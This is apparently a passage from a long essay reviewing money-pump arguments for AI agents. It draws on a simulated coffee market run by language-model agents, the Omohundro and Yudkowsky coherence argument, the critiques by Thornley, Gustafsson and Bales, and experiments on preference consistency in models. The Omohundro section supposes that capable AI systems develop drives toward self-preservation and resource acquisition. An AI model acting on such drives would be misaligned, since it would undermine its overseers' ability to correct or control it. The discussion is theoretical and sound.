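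People usually notice a money pump quickly, as the student in the 1971 interview and Chu and Chu's subjects did. An agent with a complete record should be able to do the same, but agents can't always keep one. In the coffee simulation, an agent whose history filled 85 percent of the available space had to summarize it and continue from the summary, which was supposed to include open commitments and lessons. The summary might have left out a small losing trade that looked routine at the time.

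Even a complete record helps only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. Claudius could keep notes but still went back to offering discounts. Software can easily add up a day's trades, though, and a firm could use an ordinary program that rejects any purchase of an item the agent had recently sold for less. The program could do this without understanding the agent's preferences.

A person's odd preferences affect only that person's money, but thousands of firms may use the same model and share its odd preferences. Sonnet 5.5 ran five of the six firms in the coffee simulation, so if it overvalued something, all five probably would have too. A shared weakness is more worthwhile for a trader to look for, since even a loss of 50 cents per firm adds up. It is also easier to discover and repair, because the developer may hear about it from many customers and can correct all the copies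 at once.

Repeated offers are also easier to make to software than to people. People can walk away from a persistent seller, but a purchasing agent has to read what suppliers send it. Sugiura and colleagues limited each firm to 20 commands a day, so no agent could make endless offers, but a real market may have no such limit. Every offer an agent considers also adds to its principal's bill, even if the agent refuses. Running Claude Opus 5.5 as the roaster for 90 days cost about $156 in fees.

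The biggest difference may be that the agent, unlike the subjects of the arbitrage experiments, doesn't bear the loss. In Project Deal, agents bargained on behalf of employees, and the employees with the weaker agent didn't clearly notice that they were getting worse prices. A principal who sees only a list of completed deals may not learn that the agent bought the same item three times.

Researchers could test this with few additions to the coffee simulation, which already lets firms resell goods and records every offer and trade. They could add a trader that asks the other agents for choices and prices, then makes offers based on any conflicts between their answers. A second trader would make similar offers at fair prices for comparison. Running the simulation with and without the agents' histories would show how much of the protection comes from memory. Each agent would need to be free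 to refuse offers, and the researchers would have to count the money it ended up with, including whatever it lost by turning down good offers.

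## Whether the threat of exploitation leads to expected utility maximization

Nobody has shown an AI agent losing money to a money pump, but people have long used the possibility to argue about what very capable agents will be like. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will come to resemble the agents in John von Neumann's economic theory, which maximize expected utility, and will also develop drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, creativity and acquiring resources. If this is right, we can predict a good deal about future AI agents without knowing how they will be built.

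### From sure losses to utility functions

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, explains the reasoning for a general audience. Put together with Omohundro's, it has five steps:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory, it would accept some series of choices that leaves it worse off for certain.
2. A sufficiently capable agent avoids sure losses, because it or its developers will remove the flaws that cause them.
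3. So a sufficiently capable agent has preferences that satisfy the axioms.
4. Any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if it were maximizing expected utility.
5. So a sufficiently capable agent acts as if it were maximizing expected utility.

Step 4 is a theorem that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The dispute is mostly about steps 1 and 2.

An agent with inconsistent preferences can suffer losses even without a trader. In an example of Omohundro's that Yudkowsky repeats, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and wastes a lot of time in taxis. Yudkowsky also imagines a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays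 for the transplant instead of ten dialysis machines, the hospital saves 29 fewer lives. To avoid this kind of waste, the administrator has to act as if a life had a single price in dollars, except when an item is too expensive for the remaining budget.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, still gives this argument as one reason to expect agents to maximize expected utility. It also says that a serious drawback of the classical theory is that it assumes unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that people may not be able to spot the remaining mistakes of a machine much more intelligent than they are, in which case it would look coherent to them.

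### An agent that can't decide between two offices

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes step 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms with expected utility but isn't about losses. The Dutch book theorems are about losses, but they restrict only an agent's probabilities, so an agent could satisfy those restrictions and still have circular preferences. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, concerns policies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Step 1 therefore depends on separate money-pump arguments for the axioms, and those arguments need further assumptions about how the agent trades.

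Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the axiom that an agent given any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a purchasing agent has to lease an office for a firm. Office A is central, office B is larger, and the agent prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding $100 to either office would make it prefer that one. But it may find the offices so hard to compare that it would still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because if the offices had equal utility, the agent would prefer whichever came with the extra $100, and if they had unequal utility, it would already prefer one of them.

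A trader might exploit the gap in two steps:

1. The agent holds the lease on A, and the trader offers B in exchange at no charge. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers A in exchange for B and $100. The agent has no preference between B and A with $100 less, so again it may accept.

The agent would then be back in office A and $100 poorer. Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never takes anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The agent turned down A in the first trade, and it likes A minus $100 less than A, so it refuses the second trade and keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A minus $100 to B. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits Petersen (2023) with a formal rule that makes such agents invulnerable to money pumps. These agents avoid the sure loss without maximizing expected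 utility, so they are a counterexample to step 1.

The rule needs a memory. A stateless call that saw only the second offer would have no reason to refuse it.

The rule also works less smoothly for circular preferences. Mr. S., who went round the three academic posts, has given up contract A for contract C when the dean offers him B. He prefers B to C, but under the rule he must refuse B because he likes it less than A. The rule therefore saves his money only by making him act against one of his preferences. Thornley's argument for the rule avoids this problem by assuming that the agent has no circular preferences and knows in advance which trades are coming. Thornley has since become less sure that it is reasonable to assume AI agents have this advance knowledge.

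Someone who watched the office agent only once might mistake it for an expected utility maximizer. A reader suggested to Thornley that such an agent acts as if it had picked a utility function at random before trading and then stuck to it, and Thornley thought this roughly matched a known theorem. The difference would show over many repetitions, because the agent would sometimes end up in one office and sometimes in the other, even with a $100 discount on either one.

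### Gustafsson's case for the axioms

The two-step trade works only if the agent happens to accept both offers. Gustafsson defends completeness with a longer pump that leaves less to chance. In terms of the two offices, the agent starts with A and knows that the trader will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. Keep A and pay $100.
2. Keep A and pay $200.
3. Take B instead of A for free.
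4. Take B instead of A and pay $100.

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps A for nothing. But it can't be sure that it would refuse the last one, since it has no preference between keeping A and having B with $100 less. Refusing the free B could therefore leave it with B and $100 less, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to B, so a cautious agent would take the free B. The second offer is then a choice between A with $200 less and B, and the agent might choose either. So refusing the first offer could leave it with A and $200 less, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to A with $100 less. A cautious agent would therefore accept the first offer and pay $100 for an office it already had.

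Thornley's rule defeats this pump too. An agent that has refused to pay $100 for A will not later pay $200 for it, and one that has turned down B for free will not later pay $100 for it. If the agent can count on itself to follow the rule, it can safely refuse the first offer, and it will keep all its money and end up with A or B.

Gustafsson rejects a similar rule, which is to stick to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. By the time of the last offer, the free B is gone, and Gustafsson thinks a choice should depend only on what can still happen. That is a reasonable view of what rationality requires, but it doesn't help predict what an AI agent will do. A developer can write the rule into the agent's software to save money, and the rule will do so whether or not the agent has a good reason to follow it at the last offer.

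Gustafsson's replies are stronger when the preferences are circular. An agent with such preferences can resolve to refuse every trade, but at some point it will prefer to trade, and it can then keep its resolution only by acting against that preference. It could make itself unable to trade beforehand, but that is an extra option, which may not be available or may cost more than the trader's fee. It could also come to dislike being money-pumped in itself. Gustafsson finds this irrational, because the chance to keep the original item for free has passed by the time the agent pays. Or it could change its preferences so that it wants to follow the plan. Gustafsson counts that as a victory for the money-pump argument, since the agent had to give up the preferences that made it exploitable.

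Foresight doesn't help this agent either. In the version where it immediately pays to keep what it has, the trading ends with its first decision. The argument therefore avoids a weakness critics had found in earlier versions, which depended on how the agent would reason after a mistake. If a penny more or less doesn't affect the agent's preferences, the trader can lengthen the series of threatened offers until the agent pays more than $1 million to avoid them.

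The case for the full set of axioms is still incomplete when it comes to continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 1 percent or 0.001 percent chance. That looks strange, but the agent reduces its risk each time it pays, so it suffers no sure loss. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they are in doubt if Thornley is right.

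### A sign of irrationality or a reason to change

Gustafsson thinks an agent's preferences are defective if they would lead it to pay anything for something it could have kept for free. The size of the loss doesn't matter, nor does whether a trader ever turns up. It also doesn't trouble Gustafsson that real people don't let traders exploit them repeatedly, since people who revise their preferences after a loss have learned that those preferences were defective.

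Step 2 needs much more than this. A sure loss that nobody imposes puts no pressure on the agent, and a small one may not be worth preventing. The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that avoiding exploitation will always be worth the trouble for AI. Few traders may be able to run a money pump, and a determined opponent could instead use fraud, threats or better information, which also work on an agent with consistent preferences.

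Making an agent consistent also takes effort that developers could instead spend on teaching it about financial markets, which might save it more money. And it quickly becomes impossible to calculate expected utility exactly. If 30 yes-or-no facts matter to a decision, there are more than a billion possible situations to consider. An agent can use approximations, but those may leave some inconsistencies.

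Bales finds another drawback of becoming consistent, which applies directly to Omohundro's self-improving systems. If an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is designing its own successor, it can make the successor consistent only by leaving out one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C. The original agent prefers C, so it would regard this as paying to make things worse. An agent with circular preferences may therefore have some reason not to repair them in its successor, even if it fully understands the money pump.

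Bales also points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, although this can produce circular preferences even when every director is consistent. Companies face strong competition, so the losses from circular preferences must be small or the benefits of voting must outweigh them. Bales acknowledges that this is only suggestive. A board controls its own agenda, and few traders can put a series of proposals to its vote.

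Bales expects the threat of exploitation to push AI agents closer to expected utility maximization than they would otherwise be, though not necessarily all the way. He expects this especially in situations that agents often face and where someone is likely to exploit them. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) likewise treats coherence arguments as describing a force on agents, not as a proof of how they will end up.

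Waste like that in the hospital example probably creates more of this pressure than traders do. Every poor trade-off the administrator makes wastes lives or money, even if nobody discovers the inconsistency and exploits it. But someone does have to notice the waste and trace it to its cause.

Agents could also become more like maximizers for reasons unrelated to losses in trade. *Math for AI safety* observes that reinforcement learning, the dominant method of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward and so gives them an explicit objective. If an agent trained this way acts like a maximizer, its behavior isn't evidence that a money pump would have made it one.

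### What counts as the same option

Whether an agent's behavior violates the axioms depends on how one describes its options. In an example from Bales, an agent swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Its preferences look circular, but it may have most wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, in which case it got what it wanted for its three pennies. The research group AI Impacts argues in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

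So the axioms rule out preferences only after someone has decided which differences between options count. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. Someone choosing a snack can reasonably care about the time of day, but it is much harder to see why an agent should care whether it is asked to choose between bets or to price them, if it ends up with the same things either way.

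This creates a dilemma for anyone applying the argument to preference reversals. The student in the 1971 interview chose bet B over bet A but put a higher price on A. If "bet A when choosing" and "bet A when naming a price" count as different options, his answers don't conflict and he may satisfy all the axioms, but he would still lose his points in the series of trades. If they count as the same option, he prefers B to A by one method and A to B by the other, so he has no single ordering to check against the axioms. In Gustafsson's terms, preferring X to Y means liking X at least as much as Y and not the other way round, so nobody can prefer each of two things to the other.

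The axioms take the options and the preference between them as given, so they presuppose procedure invariance. Bales, for example, defines a preference as what the agent would choose if offered both options. By that definition, the prices an agent names aren't preferences. An agent whose choices satisfy every axiom would therefore count as an expected utility maximizer, even if a trader could make money from the prices the agent had committed to. Buchanan and Foster's nearly perfect transitivity scores come from choices alone, so they can't rule this out.

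The same assumption appears in a small theorem that a critic offered in reply to Thornley. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the most an agent would pay to move from situation *x* to situation *y*. Suppose that no trader can pump the agent, meaning that the amounts around any closed loop of moves never add up to more than zero. Then the agent's preferences can't be circular:

if *f*(*x*, *y*) > 0 and *f*(*y*, *z*) > 0, then *f*(*z*, *x*) < 0.

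Otherwise the three amounts would add up to more than zero, and a trader could collect them. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only circular preferences, which is far from showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The proof also gives the agent a single amount for each move, however the trader asks. If the agent's preferences reversed depending on the type of question, *f* would need a third argument for that type, and the proof would no longer work.

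A defender of the coherence argument could reply that naming a price is itself a choice, since the student picks one number out of many and each has consequences. An agent that worked out those consequences and always picked the best would name the price that matched its choices, provided it valued the consequences the same way in both tasks. But if being asked for a price makes the agent give the prize more weight, as scale compatibility suggests, it may work out the consequences correctly and still value them differently.

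### Four ways to stop the pump

The student lost points because he bought bet A at his own high price, swapped it for B and sold B for less. He could have stopped the loss in four ways:

| Remedy | What the student does | Are his preferences now consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the price | Lowers his price for A below his price for B | Yes, for these two bets |
| Change the choice | Chooses A over B | Yes, for these two bets |
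| Refuse the trade | Keeps both answers but won't buy A at the price he named | No |
| Remember past trades | Recalls what he paid for A and won't swap it for B | No |

Memory can prevent the student's loss only if he uses it before the swap. Once he has paid 550 points for A and exchanged it for B, which can win at most 400, he is certain to lose points, and consulting a record afterward can only save him from another round. But if he refuses the swap, he gives up the bet he would rather play, just as Mr. S. would have to keep the contract he liked less.

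An agent that is losing money has a reason to stop the losses, and any of the four remedies would do that. Subjects in the arbitrage experiments, who could not refuse to trade, mostly lowered a price, but people outside the laboratory can ignore the offer. For an AI agent, the cheapest remedy may not involve changing the model. A firm that loses $20 a month to inconsistent trades won't spend $10,000 on retraining the model, because the savings would take more than 40 years to cover the cost. It might instead spend an hour on a program that compares each new trade with the earlier ones. The agent would then stop losing money in this way, but its answers would be as inconsistent as before.

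Consistent preferences have advantages, though. An agent that refuses suspicious trades will turn down some good ones, and a record of past trades doesn't help if the trader goes to another of the firm's agents that can't see it. Suppose a firm trades in 100 items. If it stores one dollar value for each and calculates every price and comparison from those values, all 4,950 pairs will be consistent without anyone checking a series of trades. For a firm that trades many goods with many partners, this could well be the cheapest protection, and it is the best case for the coherence argument. But storing values this way doesn't settle how the agent treats risk, which is the main difference between expected utility theory and a simple price list.

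An agent could also become consistent in different ways. The student could settle the conflict by favoring either bet. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a customer choosing among three pizza toppings. There are at least six consistent ways to order them, and any of these would protect the customer from paying to go round in a circle. We can therefore infer very little from the threat of exploitation about what a capable agent will want. Coherence leads to a drive for resources or self-preservation only if we add assumptions about the agent's goals.

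### Can a language model become coherent at all?

Goldstein draws the opposite conclusion from the same link between incoherence and exploitation. If the way language models produce words prevents them from becoming coherent, they will stay exploitable however capable they get, and no amount of pressure will turn them into expected utility maximizers.

Goldstein's argument about circular preferences has a counterpart for probabilities. Let A and B be two events that can't both happen, and suppose a model is torn between three views of how likely they are:

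| Weight the model gives to this view | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. But if the model always gives its most probable answer, its answers will be 30 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 30 percent for A or B. The last figure is the most probable because two of the views share it and together have 60 percent of the weight. If the model trades bets that pay $100 at prices matching these probabilities, it will buy the bets on A and B for $70 in total and sell the bet on A or B for $30. The payouts cancel out, so it loses $40 whatever happens.

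A person torn between the same three views could average them, giving 21 percent for A, 25 percent for B and 46 percent for A or B, which add up correctly. Goldstein uses this to show how people differ from language models, but it also suggests a repair. The model's underlying opinions are coherent in this example, and the incoherence comes only from reporting the most probable answer. Software that randomly sampled many of the model's answers and reported their average would nearly remove the sure loss.

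Real models don't seem to be incoherent for the reason Goldstein gives. The argument requires a model that is unsure which answer to give, but GPT-OSS-120B hardly varied its answers in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, and its answers were still slightly incoherent.

Goldstein also assumes that a model's answers to related questions all come from one consistent set of underlying opinions. This is doubtful, because models can contradict themselves when researchers reword a question. Goldstein does consider models without such opinions, which could in principle give coherent answers by treating some questions as basic and making their other answers agree with those. Such a model might predict ordinary text less accurately, so Goldstein expects training to discourage this approach, but that needs to be tested experimentally.

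The argument doesn't cover a model that can see its earlier answers. Goldstein therefore suggests that shorter conversations may be safer, because they give a model less chance to settle into stable preferences and escape the money pump. But if firms lose money because their agents forget earlier trades, they will give the agents longer records.

Even then, the firm may still be exploitable. An agent in one conversation could settle on preferring A to B, and an agent in another on preferring B to A, though each agent's preferences are consistent. If the first agent holds B and the second holds A, a trader who owns another A can swap it for the first agent's B and $5, then swap that B for the second agent's A and $5. Both agents now have what they prefer, but the firm owns the same goods as before and has $10 less.

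## Whether more capable models have more consistent preferences

If the threat of losing money makes capable agents consistent, stronger language models should contradict themselves less than weaker ones. Researchers can check this without trading with the models, by asking models of different sizes the same questions. This comparison can't show what caused any difference, since models might become more consistent as they grow even if nobody had ever exploited their contradictions for money.

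### Ranking kayaks and asteroids

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case that consistency grows with capability. In the study, 23 models had to choose between two outcomes by answering A or B. The pairs were drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. Each pair appeared in both orders, and each model usually answered ten times per order.

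They then looked for one set of utilities that would explain all of a model's choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from answer to answer, following a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)],

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With means of 1 and 0 and variances of ½ each, the model would choose *x* 84 percent of the time. Choices that go in a circle fit the formula badly.

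The utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The share of preferences that formed cycles fell below 1 percent in the largest models, compared with the 25 percent that coin flips would produce. Larger models also valued a lottery closer to the average utility of its outcomes, which is the value expected utility theory requires.

Part of this trend may just be that larger models' answers are less noisy. Smaller models were less decisive, and when answers are close to fifty-fifty, cycles appear by chance. Such cycles are of little use to a trader.

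Averaging the two orders also hides a tendency to pick the first option, which a trader could use. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A, the first option, in both orders. It took the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant A as indifference, and counting it that way improved the fit. On that reading, the model may be indifferent over a wide range of prices. If the range ran from $2,000 to $5,000, a trader who always listed the trade first could buy the car from the model for $2,000 and sell it back for $5,000, provided the model answered the same way about things it owned.

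All these results come from asking models to choose between two options. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when the researchers varied the language, punctuation, labels and wording of the question, and when they placed it after long software logs. This is good evidence of consistency within that format, but the researchers did not ask the models to put a price on the outcomes.

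The models' choices agreed less closely with their other kinds of answers. In one test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. Larger models named the option with the highest utility more often, but even the largest did so only a little over 60 percent of the time. Near ties could explain some of the misses. GPT-4o's choices also implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly.

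Other researchers have since found consistent choices too. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had models choose between tasks and again found more coherence in more capable models, though it also cites work in which models were only moderately coherent. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) had ten Llama models choose between pairs of gambles, displaying the odds and prizes in six ways. They found few clear violations of transitivity, all in versions trained for chat and none in the base models, which had learned only to predict text. That doesn't necessarily make the base models better decision makers. A model that always picked the first gamble would have no preferences between the gambles, and therefore no circular ones. It would not have counted as a violator, because the researchers combined the results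 from both orders of each pair, which would have split its choices evenly.

### Slightly better versions of the same thing

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that these tests are too easy. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the set of 500 outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing a single property. Each statement and its six versions formed a seven-step ladder. People reviewed the versions and GPT-5.5 checked that they were in the right order, which left 100 ladders.

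Each model then compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 other statements, choosing 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement over one of the others as the ladder's statement improved. A curve passed if it never fell. A curve of 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90 percent failed because it dropped from 50 to 48.

| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Curves that never fell, reasoning on |
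|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | not available |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | not available |

Size made no consistent difference. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better than GPT-5.4 even when GPT-5.4 used reasoning. Reasoning improved every GPT-5.4 model's score by at least 17 points, enough for Nano with reasoning to beat the full model without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent, but GLM-4.5 lost almost nine points with reasoning.

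When choosing between two versions of the same statement, most of the models picked the better one at least 95 percent of the time. Their preferences became contradictory only when a third statement was included, and the clearest form of this contradiction is a textbook money pump. Suppose a model prefers a reliable generator to a bicycle and an excellent generator to a reliable one, but prefers the bicycle to the excellent generator. If the model starts with the bicycle, a trader can charge it for each of three swaps that end with it holding the bicycle again.

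Many failed curves would not give a trader this opportunity, because the score does not distinguish dips that reverse a model's choice from dips that only weaken it. If a model chooses the reliable generator over the bicycle 90 percent of the time and the excellent one 80 percent, the curve fails, even though the model still usually prefers either generator to the bicycle. But the models mostly gave decisive answers, with rates near zero or 100 percent, so many of the dips may be real reversals.

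It also gives high scores to models that ignore the improvements, because a curve passes if it stays at 100 percent or at zero throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves on average, and only 58 to 64 percent of them showed a statistically clear rise. The base version of GLM-4.5 had a clear rise in 87 percent of its curves, but only 10 percent of its curves never fell. The ranking of models in the table therefore depends partly on how decisive they are.

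Ajayi and colleagues also report that coherence was lowest on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the models reproduce real disagreement in their training data. The final set contained one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom, far too few to support that.

These results can be consistent with the earlier finding of almost no cycles. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually very different, like a kayak, an asteroid and a promotion, and a model can easily rank them. The ladders place nearly identical options next to each other, where a small change in wording can affect the choice more than a small improvement does. A trader who can choose which goods to offer would also look for cycles among nearly identical options.

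### More reasoning, and prices the wrong way round

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the four axioms of expected utility theory directly in *Sparks of Rationality*. To satisfy completeness, a model had to pick the same option when the two options swapped places. To test continuity, the researchers offered a choice between a sure $20 and a lottery paying $30 or $10, raised the chance of $30 in steps of 5 percentage points, and counted how often the model switched. To test independence, they checked whether mixing the same third prize into both options changed the model's choice.

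In every family and size tested, models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that didn't. But the continuity and independence tests instructed models to maximize their monetary gain, so a model could pass by calculating averages correctly, whatever preferences it would have shown without that instruction. The completeness and transitivity tests mostly didn't specify a goal.

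The axioms concern choices, so these tests again use only one format. But the same researchers also asked for a selling price for an item the model had just received, such as a plain coffee mug or a notebook, and a buying price for the same item. Most experiments on language models don't collect both prices. People usually ask more for an item than they would pay for it. Every model tested did the opposite, including the reasoning models. Qwen3-4B would sell the items for $5.17 on average and buy them for $7.89.

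A trader needs the gap to run in this direction, and would make $2.72 per item each time round. Tak and colleagues tried to remove the gap by telling the model that it had received the item as a gift and that someone wanted to buy it. The model's selling price was $4.13, still far below its buying price. They suggest that models trained to be helpful ask for what seems a fair price instead of bargaining for themselves.

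The prices were hypothetical, and the models were small, with Qwen3-4B among the smallest. Like people who overprice a $-bet, a model that gives a price of $7.89 might refuse a plain offer at that price. Still, although reasoning improved these models' choices, it did not remove a conflict between their prices that a trader could exploit.

Evidence on other conflicts between formats is mixed. Reasoning reduced preference reversals in the experiment with four recent models, but many remained. Ford and colleagues found clear disagreements between item prices and exchange prices in all six models they tested, including the strongest. So the claim that consistency grows with capability is best supported within a single format, and there is much less evidence on whether it holds between formats.

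### Better beliefs and more human preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that newer and larger models can follow expected utility theory less closely. They gave six classic psychology questions about preferences and ten about beliefs to three models from each of four families: an older model, a newer small one and a newer large one.

One of the preference questions has two versions. In the first, the respondent has just received $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and a coin flip for another $1,000. In the second, the respondent has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for sure and a coin flip that loses $1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but because of a framing effect, most people take the sure thing in the first and the coin flip in the second.

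| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude 2 (older) | 1 of 6 preference answers like most people's |
| Claude 3 Haiku (newer, small) | 3 of 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus (newer, large) | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (older) | 2 of 10 belief answers correct |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (newer, small) | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (newer, large) | 10 of 10 |

Unlike the questions about preferences, the questions about beliefs have right answers, which a model can learn from more data and calculate with more computing power. Bini and colleagues conjecture that developers push models toward human answers on the preference questions by training them on people's feedback, but they did not test either explanation.

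Some answers are neither rational nor the ones most people give, so Claude 2 may have answered erratically where Claude 3 Opus showed a common human bias. If so, the newer model could be easier to exploit, because someone can plan trades around a bias that appears every time.

The result is also compatible with the finding that larger models rank outcomes more consistently, because a model could put 500 outcomes in a stable order and still become more willing to gamble when the same sums are presented as losses. However, the result comes from only six questions and from models released in 2023 and 2024, before developers widely trained models to reason at length. Tak and colleagues later found that reasoning models tended to maximize average winnings even without being told to, and that Qwen3-4B showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

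### What a deployed model learns from a loss

The researchers who found more consistency in stronger models did not train those models by taking money from them, so something else in the models' training probably produced the trend.

People can learn from being money-pumped. Chu and Chu's subjects needed fewer than two losing rounds on average to make their answers consistent. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, normally stay fixed after release. If the model trades through calls that keep no record of earlier trades, it will be as easy to exploit in the thousandth round as in the first. A memory of past trades can change what the model does next, but only in copies that have that memory.

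Before a loss can change the model's weights, the principal has to notice the missing money and trace it to the model's answers. The developer then has to hear about it, turn it into training data and release a new version. The principal usually can't retrain the model and so depends on the developer, who might lose a customer but otherwise loses nothing. If each firm loses only a few dollars a month, the developer may never hear about it.

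So pressure toward consistency has to come mostly from what developers reward in training, or from software that corrects a model's answers afterwards.

### Rewarding accuracy

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, made a model more consistent without trying to. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They trained Qwen3-8B on these questions with reinforcement learning. The model gave an answer and a probability *q* that the answer was right. The reward was 1 − (1 − *q*)² plus a bonus of 1 for a right answer, and −*q*² for a wrong one.

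If the answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the expected reward apart from the bonus is

2*pq* − *q*²,

which is highest when *q* = *p*. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model says 60 percent, but only 0.27 if it says 90. The bonus doesn't depend on *q*, so it leaves this incentive alone. It gives the model a reason to guess on hard questions. Without it, the model answered "Unknown" about 40 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent with it.

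Chandak and colleagues then ran the consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues designed, on questions about events as late as 2028. The trained model did 44 percent better on the measure based on arbitrage profit and 19 percent better on a statistical measure. The reward didn't penalize contradictions. But true probabilities can't contradict one another, so a model whose estimates move closer to them on each question will tend to contradict itself less.

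Subjects in the arbitrage experiments were penalized when their answers disagreed with each other, whereas the forecasting model was penalized when its answers were wrong. Developers can use the forecasting method only when the right answer eventually becomes known, which happens with an election but not with the value of a hotel room.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a way to train decisions without such answers. The researchers asked a small model how likely something was, given the evidence. They then varied the payoffs and the wording, and trained the model to choose the action with the highest expected utility according to its own stated probability. For example, if a model gives a machine a 30 percent chance of failing, it should pay $200 for a repair when a failure would cost $1,000, but not when it would cost $500. This is one of the few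 methods aimed at consistency between formats, in this case a stated probability and a choice, but it doesn't train the probability to be accurate.

Developers can also train a model's choices directly. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 choices to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. They wanted to change the model's values and trained it only on choices, so their method gives no reason to expect the model's prices to change along with its choices.

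### Penalizing contradictions

Andrews proposes adding a penalty for inconsistency during training. The penalty is zero when some set of beliefs or preferences could explain all of a model's answers, and it grows as the answers get further from fitting any such set. The developer would need only the model's own answers to made-up problems.

For probabilities, the penalty would be the guaranteed profit of the best Dutch book, which Andrews and Sarkar have measured in 15 models. For purchases, it would come from an index devised by the economist Sydney Afriat. In the earlier example, a shopper spent $52 in each of two months when the other month's basket would have cost $48. These purchases conflict unless the shopper is allowed to waste 7.7 percent of the budget ($4 of $52), and that percentage is the penalty. The money pump index is also 7.7 percent here, but it can jump when a basket changes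 slightly, which makes it awkward for training.

The remaining penalty would apply to investments that pay out in different circumstances, and checks whether an agent's beliefs and preferences are consistent with each other. Suppose an agent can buy claims that pay $1 if it rains and claims that pay $1 if it doesn't. When both cost the same, it buys more rain claims. When rain claims cost half as much as the others, it buys more of the others. No single probability of rain can explain both purchases if the agent maximizes expected utility and doesn't seek risk.

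These penalties are still proposals, although researchers have tried related methods. Andrews cites Kim and colleagues, who in 2026 fine-tuned models to reduce one kind of inconsistency in their predictions. A penalty might have little to correct in simple settings. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods, and its average score on Afriat's index was above 0.997, where 1 means perfect consistency. Harder problems with more goods might reveal more inconsistency.

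A model could also reduce the penalty to zero by spending every budget entirely on coffee. Andrews acknowledges that a coherent model can have terrible goals, and recommends using the penalties only alongside other training signals.

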